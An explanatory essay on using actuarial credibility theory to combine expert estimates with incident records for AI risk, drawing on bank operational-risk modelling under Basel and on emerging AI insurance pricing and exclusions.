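Insurers have mixed opinion with records for over a century. When a company buys cover for the first time, the insurer has no claims history for it and charges roughly what similar companies pay. As claims come in, the price moves towards the company's own record. Credibility theory, a branch of actuarial mathematics, deals with how fast it should move. Its basic formula is:

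estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior rate

The prior rate is the estimate someone would make without the record, and it can come from an expert. Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data. OWASP's 25% weight on incident data works like a Z that is the same for every risk, regardless of data quality.

### Where the weight comes from

Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, derive Z for losses at banks, and the same steps work for AI incidents. Let one unit of exposure be a million requests to an AI assistant, and suppose incidents happen independently at an unknown rate of λ per unit. If the company records k incidents in n units, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of that count for each possible λ. Without the factors that don't involve λ, it is proportional to:

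λᵏ × e^(−nλ)

The expert isn't certain about λ either, so her opinion has to be a distribution too. A gamma distribution is convenient because it has the same shape:

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Its average is a/b. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the two expressions gives the updated opinion:

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n in place of b. Its average is therefore (a + k)/(b + n), as if the expert had already seen a incidents in b units before the company started counting. Splitting the fraction in two gives the credibility formula:

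(a + k)/(b + n) = n/(n + b) × k/n + b/(n + b) × a/b

So Z = n/(n + b), where b is the amount of data that the expert's opinion is worth.

Suppose the expert expects 2 incidents per unit and her opinion counts as much as 5 units of data, so a = 10 and b = 5. The company then records 4 incidents in 5 units, or 0.8 per unit. Z is 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. If incidents continued at the recorded rate until the company had 20 units of data, Z would rise to 0.8 and the estimate would fall to 1.04.

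### Correcting for missing reports

This calculation assumes that the company records every incident. If it records only 20% of them, 5 units of use provide as much information as 1 unit with full reporting. The estimate becomes (10 + 4)/(5 + 1), or about 2.33, so the four incidents now raise the expert's figure instead of lowering it.

| Share of incidents reported | Observed rate after correction | Z | Estimate |
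|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 40% | 2 | 29% | 2.00 |
| 20% | 4 | 17% | 2.33 |
| 10% | 8 | 9% | 2.55 |

If 40% of incidents were reported, the expert's rate would produce exactly four records in 5 units. An analyst who doesn't know whether reporting is above or below 40% therefore can't tell whether the record should raise or lower the expert's estimate.

Dividing the count by 20% and entering 20 incidents in 5 units gives an estimate of 3. This is too high because the method counts 16 incidents that nobody observed as evidence.

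Uncertainty about the reporting probability is harder to handle, because the number of records depends only on that probability multiplied by the incident rate. The same count could come from many incidents with poor reporting or few incidents with good reporting, and collecting more records doesn't help to tell which. Suppose the analyst thinks 10% and 50% reporting are equally likely. At the expert's rate, 10% reporting would produce about one record and 50% would produce about five, so the four actual records make 50% about eight times as likely as 10%. The weighted estimate is 1.94, almost the same as the expert's original estimate.

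The analyst has mostly used the expert's opinion to estimate the reporting probability. If the expert is wrong about the rate, the analyst will also be wrong about the reporting probability and may never notice. An independent check, such as searching a random sample of the assistant's logs for unreported incidents, would help more than another year of records.

### When nothing severe has happened

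Now suppose the expert expects one severe incident in 100 units but is very unsure, so a = 1 and b = 100. Her 95% range runs from about 1 in 4,000 units to 1 in 27. With no severe incidents on record, the estimate changes like this:

| Units of use without a severe incident | Estimate if all are reported | Estimate if 20% are reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 101 |
| 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 120 |
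| 500 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 200 |

The 5 units that moved the estimate for ordinary incidents from 2 to 1.4 hardly change the estimate for severe incidents. They don't resolve disagreements between experts either. If a colleague who is just as unsure expects one severe incident in 1,000 units, the two experts' estimates start a factor of ten apart and are still more than a factor of five apart after 100 units without an incident.

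A single event has a much larger effect. Shevchenko and Wüthrich give the example of a bank that began collecting data two years ago and has since suffered a once-in-a-century loss. The estimate from the data alone is one such loss every two years. Combining the data with an expert prior of a = 1 and b = 100 gives one every 51 years, so the event raises the estimated frequency without being treated as a regular occurrence.

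### What is an opinion worth?

The formula needs a value for b, which is how many million requests the expert's opinion is worth. Few experts could state that number, but an analyst can calculate it from a range the expert gives. In the first example, a = 10 and b = 5 correspond to a 95% range of about 1 to 3.4 incidents per million requests. If the expert had given a range of 1.5 to 2.6, b would have been 25, and the same record would have lowered the estimate only to 1.8.

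A range about half as wide therefore gives an opinion five times the weight, which gives overconfident experts too much influence. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated, so an analyst who uses experts' ranges without adjusting them will usually give the incident record too little weight. Scoring the experts on test questions first would help, at least for risks that resemble the questions.

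Double counting is another problem. The formula assumes the expert formed her opinion without seeing the record. Suppose she has already read about the four incidents and sensibly lowered her estimate from 2 to 1.4, and her opinion now carries 10 units of information. If the analyst adds the same four incidents again, the estimate becomes (14 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 1.2. This is too low, and it appears to rest on 15 units of information when there are only 10.

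The simplest remedy is to count only incidents that happen after the expert gives her opinion. An analyst who wanted to update the Delphi panel's estimates, for example, could start counting in December 2025, since the panelists may have read about earlier incidents. This excludes most of the AI Incident Database, but the experts' opinions already reflect some of what it contains.

Old records are a problem when the systems have changed. Suppose three of the four incidents and four of the five units come from a model the company has since replaced. If the analyst gives the old model's record a quarter of its full weight, the data become 1.75 incidents in 2 units, and the estimate is 11.75/7, or about 1.7. Nothing in the record shows that a quarter is the right weight. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest that experts adjust the current estimate whenever a company introduces a new control, then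 use the result as the prior for later data. That is reasonable, but a company that changes its model every few months would rely mainly on the adjustments.

### Adding the industry's record

A company can also use other companies' records. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data and Expert Opinions* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) extends the method to include them. Industry-wide data provide the prior, and the bank's own losses and its experts' estimates then update it.

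They test it on 15 years of simulated losses at a bank with a true rate of 0.6 a year. The industry average is 0.5, with a two-thirds chance that a given bank lies between 0.25 and 0.75, which makes the industry data worth about seven years of the bank's own. The bank happens to have no losses in the first four years and ten in the next eleven. Their formulas give these estimates:

| Sources | After 4 years | After 15 years |
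|---|---|---|
| Bank's losses | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bank's losses and industry data | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| All three, with an expert who says 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| All three, with an expert who says 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

After four years, even the expert who is a third too low improves the estimate, but by the end neither expert does. This shows why expert opinion is most useful early on, though it is one simulated record, and an expert who was wrong by a factor of ten would have made the estimate worse.

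The method gives experts more weight the more closely they agree, which is risky. If three experts say 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, the formula gives each opinion about as much weight as a record of 100 incidents. But they may agree only because they read the same articles. Lambrigger and colleagues acknowledge that real experts are not independent, so adding more of them can't remove all the uncertainty. They also assume that the experts are unbiased on average. They say that only a regulator with a view of the whole market might recognise a bias, but no regulator yet has such a view of AI incidents.

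### The banks' experiment

Banks have tried combining expert estimates and incident data on a very large scale to measure operational risk. This is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and it includes fraud and legal penalties. It became a concern for regulators after a rogue trader brought down Barings Bank in 1995. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced a requirement for banks to hold capital against it. Large banks could calculate the amount with their own models under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA).

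The models had to use the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios from experts, and an assessment of the bank's business environment and controls. A typical model sorted losses into up to 56 categories, estimated how often losses in each category occurred and how large they were, and simulated the total for the coming year. The bank then needed enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst 0.1% of years.

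A few years of data can't determine such a figure. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year above $1 million, and their sizes follow a power law. If the roughly 50 losses from five years of data gave an estimated exponent of 1.3, the standard error would be about 0.18, so the true exponent could easily be 1.1 or 1.5. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss would be about $4.3 billion at 1.1 and $460 million at 1.5. Banks had to supplement the data with expert scenarios, which nobody could check.

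In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the AMA. It said that the approach was too complex, and that banks' modelling practices varied so widely that their figures were hard to compare, which had eroded confidence in capital ratios. According to the trade article *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2*, the treatment of scenarios, external losses and correlations also caused large swings in individual banks' results from one quarter to the next. The committee later withdrew the AMA.

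Sands, Liao and Ma (2016) explain in *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* why past losses were a poor guide to future ones. In a collection of 3,250 publicly disclosed losses, the largest 250 made up 85% of the total, and about three-quarters of that money went on regulatory penalties and settlements. The median time from the start of an event to its publication or settlement was six years. Penalties rose enormously after 2008, so a model based on a bank's earlier losses would have greatly underestimated its later ones. Penalties also often ended the practice that caused them, so a large loss could mean that a problem was over.

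The AMA's defenders mostly criticised its replacement, a formula that used a bank's size and its average losses over ten years but no expert scenarios. In *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) simulated banks whose risk never changed and found that, under the new formula, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance alone. They wanted regulators to keep internal models but standardise how banks built them. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), by risk managers at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, found that results generally varied more between banks under the new formula than under the AMA's method of fitting loss data. It also argued that the formula did not reward managers for reducing risk.

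These are good objections to the replacement, but they don't show that the AMA's estimates were accurate. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the AMA reborn?*, blames failings by both banks and regulators. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to keep using some of the models after the withdrawal, for the part of their capital that supervisors set case by case.

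The episode is an imperfect test of credibility theory. Shevchenko and Wüthrich wrote in 2006 that banks often combined their sources with improvised weights and rarely used Bayesian methods. Better weights would have made the models more consistent but couldn't have supplied the missing evidence about extreme losses. Banks also had a financial incentive to prefer assumptions that lowered their required capital, and a company that calculates its own AI risk may have a similar incentive.

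Sands and colleagues would use statistical models only for frequent losses, such as card fraud. A minimum based on the bank's size and a regulator's structured judgment would cover the rest. They also object to how long the new formula penalises a bank for old losses. Analysts estimated that the formula would cut Lloyds's main capital ratio by 3.9 percentage points, of which 2.1 came from a type of insurance that the bank no longer sold.

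### Pricing AI insurance

Insurers now have to price AI risks with even less history. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the companies that deploy AI, the customers who want cover, barely appear.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose using tests in place of the missing claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in showing that such risks are insurable. Their outline of a premium is:

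premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The insurer estimates the probability of failure by running the customer's system through simulated work. Severity can be estimated from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, since a data breach may cost much the same whether an employee or an AI agent caused it. Attempts to break the system indicate how bad a failure could get. The system and sector factors adjust for safeguards and type of business, and the accumulation factor accounts for the chance that many customers suffer losses together.

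In an invented example, an agent makes 2 costly errors in 10,000 simulated requests. At a million requests a year and $500 per error, the expected loss is $100,000. With factors of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky sector and 1.2 for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is:

$100,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.2 / 0.9 = $160,000

Two errors are too few to set a precise premium, since the 95% interval for the error rate gives premiums from about $19,000 to $580,000. More test runs would narrow that range cheaply, a big advantage over waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues add that tests measure the current system, while claims tables describe systems that companies may already have replaced. But a simulation can miss what real customers do, and the three adjustment factors are still largely matters of judgment. An insurer could use the test result as the prior in the credibility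 formula and correct it as claims come in.

Cruder prices may be enough to keep an insurer solvent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that premiums based on easily verified facts, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sector its products serve, can stay in line with claims. Such premiums would discourage risky activity but would do little to reward a company for being careful.

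Other insurers avoid the problem by excluding AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

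*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations on which insurers had a visible position, 53% were covered, 20% were excluded, and 27% fell under older policies that don't clearly cover or exclude AI. The 53% figure is probably too high because it is based on insurers' advertising, not their contracts. Several insurers advertise cover for false answers from AI while others exclude them, so an exclusion doesn't show that a risk is unusually large, or even that nobody can price it.

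A credibility formula for the average claim rate would give the same estimate whether customers' losses are independent or happen together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. The expected loss is $10 million in either case. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers depend on one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, which could bankrupt the insurer. Three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one failed AI model harms many insured companies at once.
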